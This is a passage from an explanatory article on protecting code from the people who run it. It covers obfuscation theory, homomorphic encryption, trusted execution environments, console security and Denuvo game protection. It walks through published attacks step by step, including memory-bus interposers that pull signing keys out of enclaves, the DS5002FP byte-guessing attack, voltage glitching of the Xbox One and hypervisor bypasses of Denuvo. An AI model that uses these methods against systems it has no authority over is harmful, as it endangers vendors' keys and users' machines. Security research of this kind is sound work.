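2. The program then never returns the message. It behaves exactly like a program of the same size that always returns 0 and contains no message. Under iO, nobody can tell the two apart, so the obfuscated code must hide the message.
3. Now suppose the developer chose a secret number p and set y = G(p). Nobody can feasibly distinguish this y from a random one, so the message stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know p. Someone who does know p can enter it and read the message.

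For an ordinary algorithm, the guarantee is harder to interpret. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved in 2007 that an efficient iO method is also the best possible obfuscation, meaning that its output leaks no more than any other program of the same size with the same behaviour. A vendor therefore can't do better with another method without allowing a larger program. But if every such program reveals how the algorithm works, the obfuscated one will too.

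For years, nobody knew whether iO was achievable. Early candidates relied on new mathematical tools, and attackers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, presented at a conference in 2021, proved that iO exists for all programs expressed as circuits if four assumptions hold:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Nobody can efficiently find secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong.
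- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large prime fields.** Here, most of the equations are exactly right, and a few are wrong by a random amount.
- **Simple pseudorandom generators.** There are secure generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, even though the output is considerably longer than the input.
- **Hardness in groups with pairings.** Certain problems on specially chosen elliptic curves are hard. Cryptographers already use such curves in other systems.

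All four problems must be subexponentially hard, meaning that for some constant ε above 0, no attack on a problem of size n succeeds in time 2^(n^ε). Cryptographers had studied each assumption for other purposes, which made the result far more convincing than earlier candidates. In 2022 the same researchers removed the need for LWE. Neither version would be secure against a large quantum computer, which could solve the elliptic-curve problems.

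### The cost of provable obfuscation

These proofs show that the overhead grows as some power of the program's size, but that power can be large. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews how researchers have reduced it. One early line of constructions produced obfuscated programs whose size grew as s^10.92 for an original of size s, and later work lowered this to s⁵. Ignoring constant factors, a program of 1,000 operations would grow to about 10³³ units in the first case and 10¹⁵ in the second. With newer methods, the obfuscated program's size grows almost in proportion to the original's, if there is a short proof that the programs being compared are equivalent.

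Apon, Huang and colleagues built the first obfuscator based on a cryptographic construction of this kind, described in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*. Many constructions first build functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. Earlier methods of turning this into iO had to run the encryption procedure again inside the obfuscated program for every bit of the input, which was one of the most computationally demanding steps. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces these repeated encryptions with matrix multiplications.

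Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster. In an abstract revised in June 2026, they still describe iO as "far from practical". The speedup applies to only one part of the calculation, and decryption under the functional encryption scheme now takes nearly all the time.

The 2025 Diamond iO software implements only part of the design. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) lists among its limitations that it encrypts a fixed key instead of the whole program, supports only linear operations on the encrypted data, and uses security settings that may be too optimistic. There is therefore no meaningful running time yet for a complete obfuscated program.

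The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists support for programs with inputs of at least 64 bits as an aim for 2026, and lists the work as 10% complete. For very short inputs, iO is trivial because a vendor can publish a complete table of answers, and programs with the same behaviour have the same table. With one-byte answers, the table takes 64 kilobytes for a 16-bit input, but would take 18 million terabytes for a 64-bit input, which is about eight typed characters. The roadmap's target is therefore roughly the input length at which provable obfuscation would start to do something that a table can't.

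### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use. A toy scheme, simplified from one that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, shows how it works. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the user picks random numbers q and r, with r small, and calculates

c = p × q + 2r + m.

To decrypt, the user divides c by p. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. With p = 101, the bit 1 might become 712, which is 101 × 7 + 2 × 2 + 1. The bit 0 might become 511, which is 101 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 0.

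A computer without the key can now calculate with these numbers:

| Calculation | Result | Remainder after division by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 511 | 1,223 | 11 | 1, the correct XOR of 1 and 0 |
| 712 × 511 | 363,832 | 30 | 0, the correct AND of 1 and 0 |
| 363,832 × 712 | 259,048,384 | 49 | 1, but the correct AND is 0 |

Any program can be built from XOR, AND and the constant 1, so in principle the computer can run any program this way. The calculation in the last row fails because the random part of each number, called noise, grew too large. It went from 5 and 6 to 30 after one multiplication, and would have reached 150 after the next. That is more than 101, so the remainder wrapped around and gave the wrong answer. In 2009, Craig Gentry found a way to reduce the noise by running the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data. This step, called bootstrapping, allows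 calculations of any length but takes up much of the computing time.

Speeds have improved, but encrypted computation is still very slow for neural networks. In 2016, the CryptoNets system took 250 seconds to recognise handwritten digits, though it could process 4,096 images in that time. In 2024, Moon and colleagues reported that their system THOR took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a small language model, on a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same job takes a few thousandths of a second without encryption, so encryption makes it around 100,000 times slower.

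Both systems encrypted the user's data and left the model's weights readable on the server. To protect a model on a customer's machine, a vendor would instead need to encrypt the weights with its own key, send them to the customer, and let the customer's machine run the model. This would generally be even slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one.

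The larger problem is that the result comes out encrypted under the vendor's key, so the customer can't read it. If the vendor supplies the key, the customer can decrypt the weights as well. The vendor could keep the key and decrypt each result on its own server, but the customer would then need a connection, and the vendor would see every answer. The server would also have to verify that each request contained a result. Otherwise, the customer could send the encrypted weights and get them back decrypted.

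The vendor needs a small program on the customer's machine that contains the key and decrypts only genuine results. But the customer can inspect that program too, so hiding its key requires obfuscation. Cryptographers have combined homomorphic encryption with an obfuscated decryption program since the first iO proposal for general circuits in 2013, and the roadmap in Suegami's slides includes this as a later step. Homomorphic encryption refutes the first premise for the calculation itself, but on its own it can't give the customer a readable answer without a key that would also expose the program.

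### New attacks in 2026

Several results from 2026, many found with AI, concern the assumptions behind these methods. Practical homomorphic encryption usually relies on versions of LWE called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, whose equations follow a regular pattern that makes them faster to process. Attackers might be able to use this pattern too.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, its running time for a structure of fixed rank and size n is n^O(log n), which grows far more slowly than the exponential time researchers had expected. But the constants are so large that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest of the new encryption standards. The findings include no faster attack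 for ordinary computers, and some of them strengthen the case for LWE without the pattern.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack's advantage appears only at extremely large sizes, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. Homomorphic encryption often uses sizes in the thousands or tens of thousands, so improved versions of the attack could affect it sooner. CIRG's cost estimate covers only the standards.

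Attacks with ordinary computers have had a more immediate effect. Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, showed that structured LWE is weaker than plain LWE at realistic sizes. Hou and Jiang (2026), in *Careful with the Ring*, used this structure to speed up attacks on homomorphic encryption by a factor of up to about 8,000, or 13 bits. They found that 12 of 16 recent parameter sets designed for 128-bit security now fall short of it. Breaking these schemes would still take an enormous amount of computation, and developers can restore the margin with larger parameters, which make the calculations slower.

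OpenAI and Anthropic also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to solve large logic puzzles. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms for puzzles with n variables take time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

which is only slightly better than exponential. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. CIRG mentions that the result has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, also with ordinary computers.

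Researchers have also made progress on LPN. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the first subexponential algorithm for proving that a random set of noisy equations has no good solution. Since 2003, cryptographers have known a slightly subexponential algorithm for telling noisy equations from random ones.

None of these results breaks the construction by Jain and colleagues. Its earlier version uses LWE without the regular pattern, and the 2022 version doesn't use LWE. The construction's LPN assumption also allows for attacks only slightly faster than exponential. The security of the newer lattice-based constructions, including Diamond iO, is less certain. They aim to resist quantum computers but depend on assumptions that cryptographers have studied for only a few years, and attacks published in 2025 broke some versions of one of those assumptions.

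In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not identify which. They said the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. If the weaknesses involve elliptic curves, they could affect the pairing assumption behind the 2020 construction.

A vendor that ships encrypted or obfuscated code is especially vulnerable to attacks discovered later, because attackers can keep the old files even if the vendor replaces a weak cipher in the next version.

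### Copying the program or learning its answers

Even perfect obfuscation would not stop a customer from copying the program, since a copied file runs as well as the original. The virtual black box definition limits only what an attacker can learn from the code, and someone who distributes pirated copies doesn't need to learn anything.

Quantum physics offers a theoretical exception, because nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) is part of research on building such a state into the program. So far, the proofs cover only certain kinds of cryptographic function, and every customer would need a quantum computer.

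Obfuscation also can't hide anything that the program's outputs reveal. An attacker who knows that a function has the form ax + b can recover a and b from two outputs. For the function (x + 3) × 2, input 0 gives 6 and input 1 gives 8, so b = 6 and a = 2. The definition of a virtual black box allows this, because the simulator can also get the function's outputs for inputs it chooses.

Unlike a vendor's server, an obfuscated program on the customer's machine can't by itself limit how many questions the customer asks. If the program counts the questions and stops after 1,000, the customer can reset the count each time by restoring a copy of the program's memory saved before the first question.

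## Processors that keep decrypted code from their owner

White-box ciphers fail because the program has to contain its own key. A hardware designer can instead put the key inside a chip that the owner can't inspect. The program arrives encrypted, the chip decrypts it, and the decrypted code never leaves the chip. This design accepts the first premise but challenges the second, that the owner can observe everything the machine does.

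### An early encrypted processor

The DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor microcontroller, worked this way in the 1990s, in products such as payment terminals and pay-TV decoders. Its program was stored in an ordinary memory chip beside the processor, encrypted with a 64-bit key that the processor generated at random and stored internally. In the datasheet, now published by Analog Devices, Dallas promised that learning anything about the memory's contents would take "a massive effort".

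In 1998, Markus Kuhn published an attack that required neither finding the key nor opening the chip. The processor encrypted each byte separately, in a way that depended on the byte's address. Each address had only 256 possible encrypted bytes, so an attacker could try them all. Kuhn supplied his own bytes in place of the memory chip's and watched how the processor reacted.

The processor used a well-known instruction set, in which the three bytes 75 90 nn put the number nn on eight output pins. The attack works like this:

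1. The attacker resets the processor and feeds it three guessed bytes. The first two have 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible combinations.
2. Most combinations decrypt to some other instruction. When the first two bytes happen to decrypt to 75 90, the pins show the decrypted third byte, and they change whenever the attacker changes that byte.
3. The attacker tries all 256 values of the third byte and notes what the pins show. This gives a complete decryption table for that address.
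4. The attacker moves the instruction along one address at a time and builds more tables, until there are enough to write a short program in encrypted form. That program reads the original memory and sends it to the pins, decrypted.

Kuhn's attack worked regardless of the cipher's strength, because the processor did the decrypting. It depended on the processor encrypting memory one byte at a time and running any bytes it received. Current processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, each with 2¹²⁸ possible encrypted forms, too many to try.

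### From encrypted memory to a released key

A modern trusted execution environment (TEE) also lets a vendor check the chip before sending it anything secret. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a virtual machine, meaning a complete operating system that runs under a hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain its mechanisms in detail. A software vendor could use them to deliver secret code in five steps:

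1. Memory encryption: a small security processor on the chip creates a random key for the virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's private data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on return. The hypervisor never has the key.
2. Isolation: encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from swapping encrypted pages or putting back old ones. The system therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and the address where it belongs. If an access doesn't match the table, the processor raises an error.
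3. Measurement: as the starting program loads, the security processor hashes it page by page. Each result includes the one before: hᵢ = SHA-384(hᵢ₋₁, hash of page i, its address, type and permissions). Changing one byte, or the order of the pages, changes the final hash.
4. Attestation: the running program creates a pair of encryption keys and requests a signed report. The report contains the final hash, the firmware version and 64 bytes chosen by the program, which it uses for a hash of its public key and a random number from the vendor. The random number shows that the report is new.
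5. Key release: the vendor checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measured hash with the one it expects. It then encrypts the code's key with the program's public key. Only the program in protected memory can recover the code's key, decrypt the secret code and run it.

The starting program isn't secret, because it loads before the vendor has checked anything. The protection applies to the code that arrives afterwards.

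These steps defeat observation tools that work well on an ordinary PC. A hypervisor beneath the virtual machine can read only encrypted memory and registers. An emulator could run the starting program perfectly, but it couldn't sign the report, so the vendor wouldn't send the key. However, an attacker who obtains a signing key can run the program in an emulator and sign a false report that it is running on a genuine protected machine.

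### What the products promise and exclude

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell several versions of this idea, mainly for cloud customers who want to rent a server without letting the provider's staff or software read their data.

| Technology | What it hides, and from whom | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application, called an enclave, from the operating system and hypervisor | Most physical attacks on servers |
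| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine, from the hypervisor and the cloud's administrators | Most physical attacks; leaks through caches and timing that software can prevent |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's memory and registers, from the hypervisor | Invasive physical attacks; leaks through caches and timing; flaws in the protected program |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Code and data on a graphics processor and on their way to it, from the rest of the machine | Sophisticated physical attacks; it also relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor |

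None of them guarantees that the program will run, since the owner can always switch off the machine.

The exclusions for caches and timing matter in practice. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel acknowledges research in which a malicious host inferred data from protected virtual machines by observing shared parts of the processor. Intel leaves preventing such attacks to the developers of the protected software, who have to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

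Software attacks can also reach the signing key. AMD derives a separate key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret seed in the chip. In simplified form, the key for version v comes from hashing the seed 255 − v times. Firmware version 10 can't calculate the key for version 11, because that would require reversing a hash. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to impersonate an updated machine.

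Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed itself from first-generation SEV-SNP chips. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had blocked that code from reading the fuses that store the seed, but the code could still write to security-critical fuses, which was enough to recover the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. The attack works entirely in software, but the attacker must be able to replace the machine's firmware, as a server's owner can.

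### Reading encrypted memory for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on current Intel and AMD servers. It uses an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the signals passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal recorder.

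The interposer captures only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext. An observer who records 7F, C3 and 7F at one address knows that the first and third values were equal, but not what they were. If the observer can also work out which ciphertext stands for each likely value, they can read the recording.

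The researchers used this to steal a signing key:

1. Their equipment could watch only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels. They modified the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted would be on that channel.
2. The processor normally keeps recently used data in its caches, where it is unencrypted and out of the interposer's reach. They repeatedly flushed the caches to force the data out to memory, and controlled the enclave's progress so that they could record at the right moments.
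3. They waited for the enclave to create an ECDSA signature. The code processes the signature's secret number, k, a few bits at a time and picks an entry from a table for each group of bits.
4. They built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries, then matched the ciphertext of each entry the code picked.

Suppose the code handles two bits at a time, and the dictionary, with shortened ciphertexts, is 00 = A1, 01 = C3, 10 = 7F and 11 = 2E. If the interposer records 7F, C3, 7F, then k is 10 01 10 in binary, or 38. As in the WhibOx signature contest, anyone who knows k can calculate the signing key from the signature. The researchers needed to observe only one signing operation.

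Researchers extracted an Intel Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign a machine's reports, from a server with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. With this key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. A vendor checking such a report would find nothing wrong and would send its decryption key to an unprotected machine.

The forged reports also undermined NVIDIA's protection, even though the attack didn't extract a key from a graphics processor. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged report for the main processor. Both applications they tested, one of them an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

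Better protection for the attestation keys would not have been enough, because the interposer could also read other private keys from an enclave. The Secret Network, a blockchain system, gives all its validating machines the same master key, held in SGX enclaves. The researchers read one such private key from a single machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. A vendor that encrypts its program with one key for all customers takes a similar risk, because a single compromised machine exposes every copy.

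On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers used the interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, but the researchers could still work out the keys from the encrypted values in memory. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop the interposer, which is attached to the memory bus. This part of the work did not extract AMD's own attestation keys.

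Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* includes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack" that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. An intruder in a cloud data centre would have to gain both physical access and control of the kernel, both of which a machine's owner already has.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and the missing fix

Shortly before TEE.fail, researchers published two related attacks on older servers, which use DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, is by some of the same researchers as TEE.fail and also builds a dictionary of ciphertexts. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts the cost of WireTap's tools at about $1,000.

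Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The board interferes with memory, rather than only recording it, by making two addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can use the second address to copy a protected page's ciphertext and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt it as usual. Intel (2025) confirms that this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

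The older SGX on desktop and laptop processors resisted these attacks by changing an input to the encryption on every write, so an attacker could not recognise repeated data by its ciphertext. Intel gave this up on servers to expand protected memory from 512 MB to as much as 1 TB. It has since discontinued SGX on consumer processors, partly for performance reasons (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

Intel and AMD both say they don't promise protection against these attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel maintains its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists three affected generations of its Xeon server processors. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes the security expert HD Moore, who was surprised that the companies would say "physical access is somehow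 out of scope when it's the entire point".

The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its building but does not trust every administrator or piece of software there. It does not help a vendor whose customers keep the hardware at home.

Some hardware protections are only partial. Newer Xeon processors have a mode that stores a short check value with each block of memory, which can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But a physical attacker can put back an old block with its old check value. Intel (2026) therefore lists no defence against physical replay in its table of protections, even with this mode switched on. AMD has added a startup check for duplicate addresses, but Battering RAM can create them after the check has finished.

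Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Software can reduce the leak by mixing new random values into sensitive data each time it writes the data, but this uses extra memory.

Some operators now check that a processor is in a known data centre before trusting it, or accept only processors on an approved list. This helps with rented servers, but a vendor selling to the public can't use a location check because it would reject every customer who runs the software at home.

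### A console built to resist its buyers

The Xbox One is the best counterexample to the second premise. Microsoft's staff profile *Tony Chen* describes Chen's work with the company's hardware team and AMD to prevent cheating and piracy on the console. In the abstract of the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) explains that the designers treated all data from the flash storage, hard drive and main memory as untrustworthy.

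3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises the reasoning in another of Chen's talks. Console makers sell the machines below cost and earn their money from games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Altering a chip with 28-nanometre features would cost far more than that, so the designers trusted only the processor. They assumed the owner could connect equipment to every pin.

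The main memory consisted of ordinary DDR3 chips on the circuit board, as a teardown by TechInsights (2013) found. The protection was in the custom processor:

- It decrypted each game internally, then encrypted it with a different key before storing it in main memory.
- A separate security processor checked each stage of the start-up process and prevented a return to older, vulnerable versions.
- Each key was available only at the stage that needed it. Only the boot ROM, the first code to run, could use the global key.
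- The system files were read-only, and the console checked them, so a restart returned it to a known state.

The designers also planned for some of these layers to fail. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), an attacker who broke one version of the system software would not get the keys to decrypt later versions. The boot ROM was the exception, because its code was part of the silicon and Microsoft could not replace it.

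Protection depends on the details of a console's design. The first Xbox sent its secret start-up code between chips unencrypted, and a researcher recorded it with simple custom hardware. The Xbox 360 had memory encryption, integrity checks and a boot ROM inside the processor, as icode4.coffee describes, but hackers broke it with the Reset Glitch Hack.

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013. In 2019, Chen said that nobody had cracked it to enable piracy or cheating in almost six years. In 2024, a researcher released an exploit for the kernel of the operating system that runs its apps, but the exploit did not break the hypervisor underneath.

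The Xbox One's boot ROM resisted attack until March 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. It uses voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip executes an instruction incorrectly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes two glitches. The first makes the security processor skip the loop that sets up its memory protection. The second corrupts a copying operation so that the processor jumps into data the attacker supplied and runs it as code.

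Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt took a second, success would take just under three hours on average. Finding the right timing took millions of attempts, guided by measurements of the chip's power use. The attack takes effect before the processor checks any signatures, so it doesn't require breaking the console's cryptography.

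An attack has broken the Xbox One's protection. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes a description of it as a complete compromise that lets an attacker run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. But the attack applies only to early versions of the hardware, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use.

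The boot ROM had gone unbroken for more than 12 years, well past the release of the console's successor in 2020. A lack of interest may partly explain this. Commenters on Hacker News point out that pirates could often get the same games on PC, and that an official developer mode let people run home-made software without breaking the console's security. Those alternatives probably reduced the number of people trying to break the boot ROM, but they don't explain why it took so much work to break in 2026.

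### Consoles, phones and general-purpose machines

The Xbox One and the servers that TEE.fail broke both encrypt their memory. An important difference is who controls the rest of the system.

| | Sealed console | Phone | General-purpose server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the operating system | The console maker | The phone maker, unless it lets the owner unlock the phone | The owner |
| Whose code can use the protected hardware | The console maker's and approved games | Mostly the phone maker's and its partners' | Anyone's |
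| Where the main memory is | Soldered to the board | Often stacked on the processor | Usually in removable modules |

TEE.fail required a modified kernel to put secrets on the right memory channel and control the enclave's progress. A console buyer can't install a modified kernel without first breaking the start-up checks. Someone who attached a recorder to the Xbox One's memory would therefore have much less control over what it captured. Server owners need to run their own operating systems and replace memory modules, and both abilities help an attacker.

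Phones also check their system software at start-up, and memory stacked on the processor leaves no slot for an interposer. But an ordinary app usually runs outside the phone's most protected areas, which handle tasks such as storing payment keys and decrypting films. Even if the app can request attestation that the phone is unmodified, an attacker who controls the operating system may still be able to read the app's memory.

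PC software gets the least help from hardware. New consumer Intel processors no longer have SGX. Ars Technica's *Following user outcry, AMD reinstates memory encryption in consumer CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD is bringing back memory encryption. Encrypting all of a PC's memory with a single key protects the owner from someone who steals or probes the memory, but the owner's operating system still reads everything in decrypted form.

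## How much time protection buys, against people and AI agents

The designers of the Xbox One only needed an attack to cost more than the games it would yield. Most software vendors have no custom chip, so they usually try to slow the attacker down. This works as long as the fourth premise, that the attacker has enough time and money for the work, is false. The premise can be false when a program is released and true a few months later, but some products only need protection for those first few months.

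PC games provide the best public record of such delays, because crackers, the people who break the games' protection, announce when they succeed. Many large publishers use Denuvo, made by the security company Irdeto. Denuvo checks the customer's hardware, contacts an activation server and runs parts of the game through a custom interpreter. Irdeto's *Video Game Anti-Piracy* promises only that this will "significantly delay cracking" and protect revenue around a game's launch.

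### Denuvo from 2014 to 2025

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes a contest in which each side was ahead for a year or two at a time:

| Version or period | How long protection lasted |
|---|---|
| First version, 2014 | About a month |
| Upgraded version, until 2017 | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Crackers often released games on launch day |
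| 2018, after Denuvo added VMProtect's obfuscation | Weeks or months for each game |
| 2019 | Crackers caught up again |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell well after launch |

The last period is the longest, and technology explains only part of its length. Apparently only two crackers were working on Denuvo in those years, first Empress and then voices38. The work takes rare skill, patience and a lot of free time, and crackers mostly do it unpaid. The games that were cracked show that the protection was breakable. For the other games, the fourth premise was false in practice, because the few people who could do the work did not get to them.

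A protection that depends on a shortage of experts can fail suddenly if more experts appear or if someone finds a method that needs less expertise. Someone found such a method in December 2025.

### Answering the checks without reading them

That month, a group called MKDev published a proof-of-concept bypass of Denuvo for the game *Persona 5 Royal*. It used a hypervisor running beneath Windows to answer Denuvo's checks. Other groups adapted the idea to new games, and in early 2026 they released bypasses for *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its launch and for *Crimson Desert* on its launch day.

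Tom's Hardware distinguishes this bypass from a crack. A crack changes the game's code to remove or disable the protection, so the cracker has to find the checks and understand them well enough to change them safely. The custom interpreter makes that slow. A bypass leaves Denuvo's code unchanged, as TechSpot notes.

As a simplified example, suppose a protected function reads a description of the computer, processes it with a million disguised instructions and lets the game continue only if the result matches the customer's licence. A cracker who attacks the function directly has to deal with those million instructions. One who controls the layer beneath Windows can avoid that work by making every computer report the description of a licensed one. The disguised instructions then run correctly and produce the result the licence requires, without the cracker having to know what they do.

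Obfuscation helps little here, because the attacker needs to know only which queries the program sends and which responses it accepts. The queries have to leave the protected code to reach the hardware, and the machine's owner controls that route.

To use the bypass, people have to turn off several Windows security features and let a stranger's software run with more privilege than the operating system. Tom's Hardware warns that this could leave hundreds of thousands of computers exposed, because many users will not turn the features back on. Well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until the bypass developers removed the riskiest requirements.

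### Irdeto's response

Irdeto said it was working on a countermeasure that would not run at the hypervisor's level or slow games down. TechSpot mentions one later release, the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, that took days rather than hours to crack, though one game is not much evidence of improvement.

Timing tests can often reveal a hypervisor, even though Denuvo runs as an ordinary application and the bypass runs below Windows. One of the people releasing bypasses, known as Kirigiri, therefore went too far in arguing that this arrangement meant Denuvo could never properly detect them. The harder problem for Irdeto is that Windows 11 itself commonly runs on Microsoft's hypervisor, so rejecting every computer with one would lock out a great many paying customers.

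Irdeto also went to court through its subsidiary Denuvo GmbH, which sued voices38 on 14 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Voices38 makes traditional cracks, which do not require users to weaken Windows security, and had released five in one day that month. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the complaint lists 26 games. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them, so it relies on the US law against circumventing technical locks, which lets anyone harmed by this sue. It wants damages and an order that would also cover future games.

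Denuvo does not know who voices38 is. Its complaint lists a Discord user ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles, and the company hopes one of them leads to a real name. A cracker usually has to buy a game before cracking it, and Steam purchases leave payment details. Van der Sar points out that even an undefended case could help Denuvo, because a court order would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed.

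VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports voices38's public reply to the lawsuit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." The lawsuit had more effect on DenuvOwO, the group behind most of the bypasses, which disbanded within two weeks even though the suit did not name it. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, credits the group with more than 60 major games. He also reports that another group, RUNE, can now defeat Denuvo combined with VMProtect. He cites a forum user who suspects that every release contains the bypass's source code, which would let others continue the work.

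At the end of September 2026, Irdeto had scared off its most productive opponents, but the method was public and at least two capable crackers or groups remained. The risk of being sued can also deter attackers, and here it seems to have stopped people whom the technology had not.

### What a delay is worth

Irdeto's customers pay for early sales, and there is one serious estimate of what those are worth. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, published it in the journal *Entertainment Computing* in 2024. He studied 86 games released on Steam with Denuvo between September 2014 and December 2022. WN Hub gives his estimates of how the loss depends on timing:

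| When crackers break the game | Revenue lost, compared with an unbroken game |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

Crackers might prefer popular games, which would sell well even after a crack, so simply comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could hide the damage. Volckmann therefore relied on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage quoted by TweakTown. If luck largely determines whether a game is cracked in week 2 or week 10, games still uncracked in week 2 are a fair guide to what a game cracked that week would otherwise have earned.

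The loss from a crack shrinks over time mainly because a game's revenue does. If a crack always removed a fifth of the remaining revenue, a 5% loss from a crack at week six would mean that only a quarter of the total revenue was left by then. heise online reports that games earn so little after twelve weeks that a crack makes practically no difference. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo at that point and perhaps win over customers who dislike it. He saw "little justification" for keeping it longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

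The 20% figure is uncertain, and press reports give different averages. heise online reports a mean loss of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average of 19%. More importantly, Volckmann had no sales figures. He estimated revenue from the number of Steam user reviews and players, so a change in the share of buyers who write reviews would look like a change in sales.

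The assumption of randomness is also questionable, because only two crackers were active for several years and their tastes strongly influenced which games were cracked and when. Every game in the study used Denuvo, so the comparison does not show how many customers Denuvo drives away through slower performance or failed activations.

The data also end three years before the first hypervisor bypass. An ordinary crack is easy to use, whereas a bypass requires users to weaken their computer's security. A bypass may therefore reduce the publisher's sales less than a crack does, but nobody has measured this.

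### A break-even example

Suppose that a publisher expects a game to earn $10 million if nobody cracks it, and that without protection, pirated copies would appear on the first day. Licensing Denuvo, building it into the game and handling the resulting complaints would cost $300,000, a figure invented for this example.

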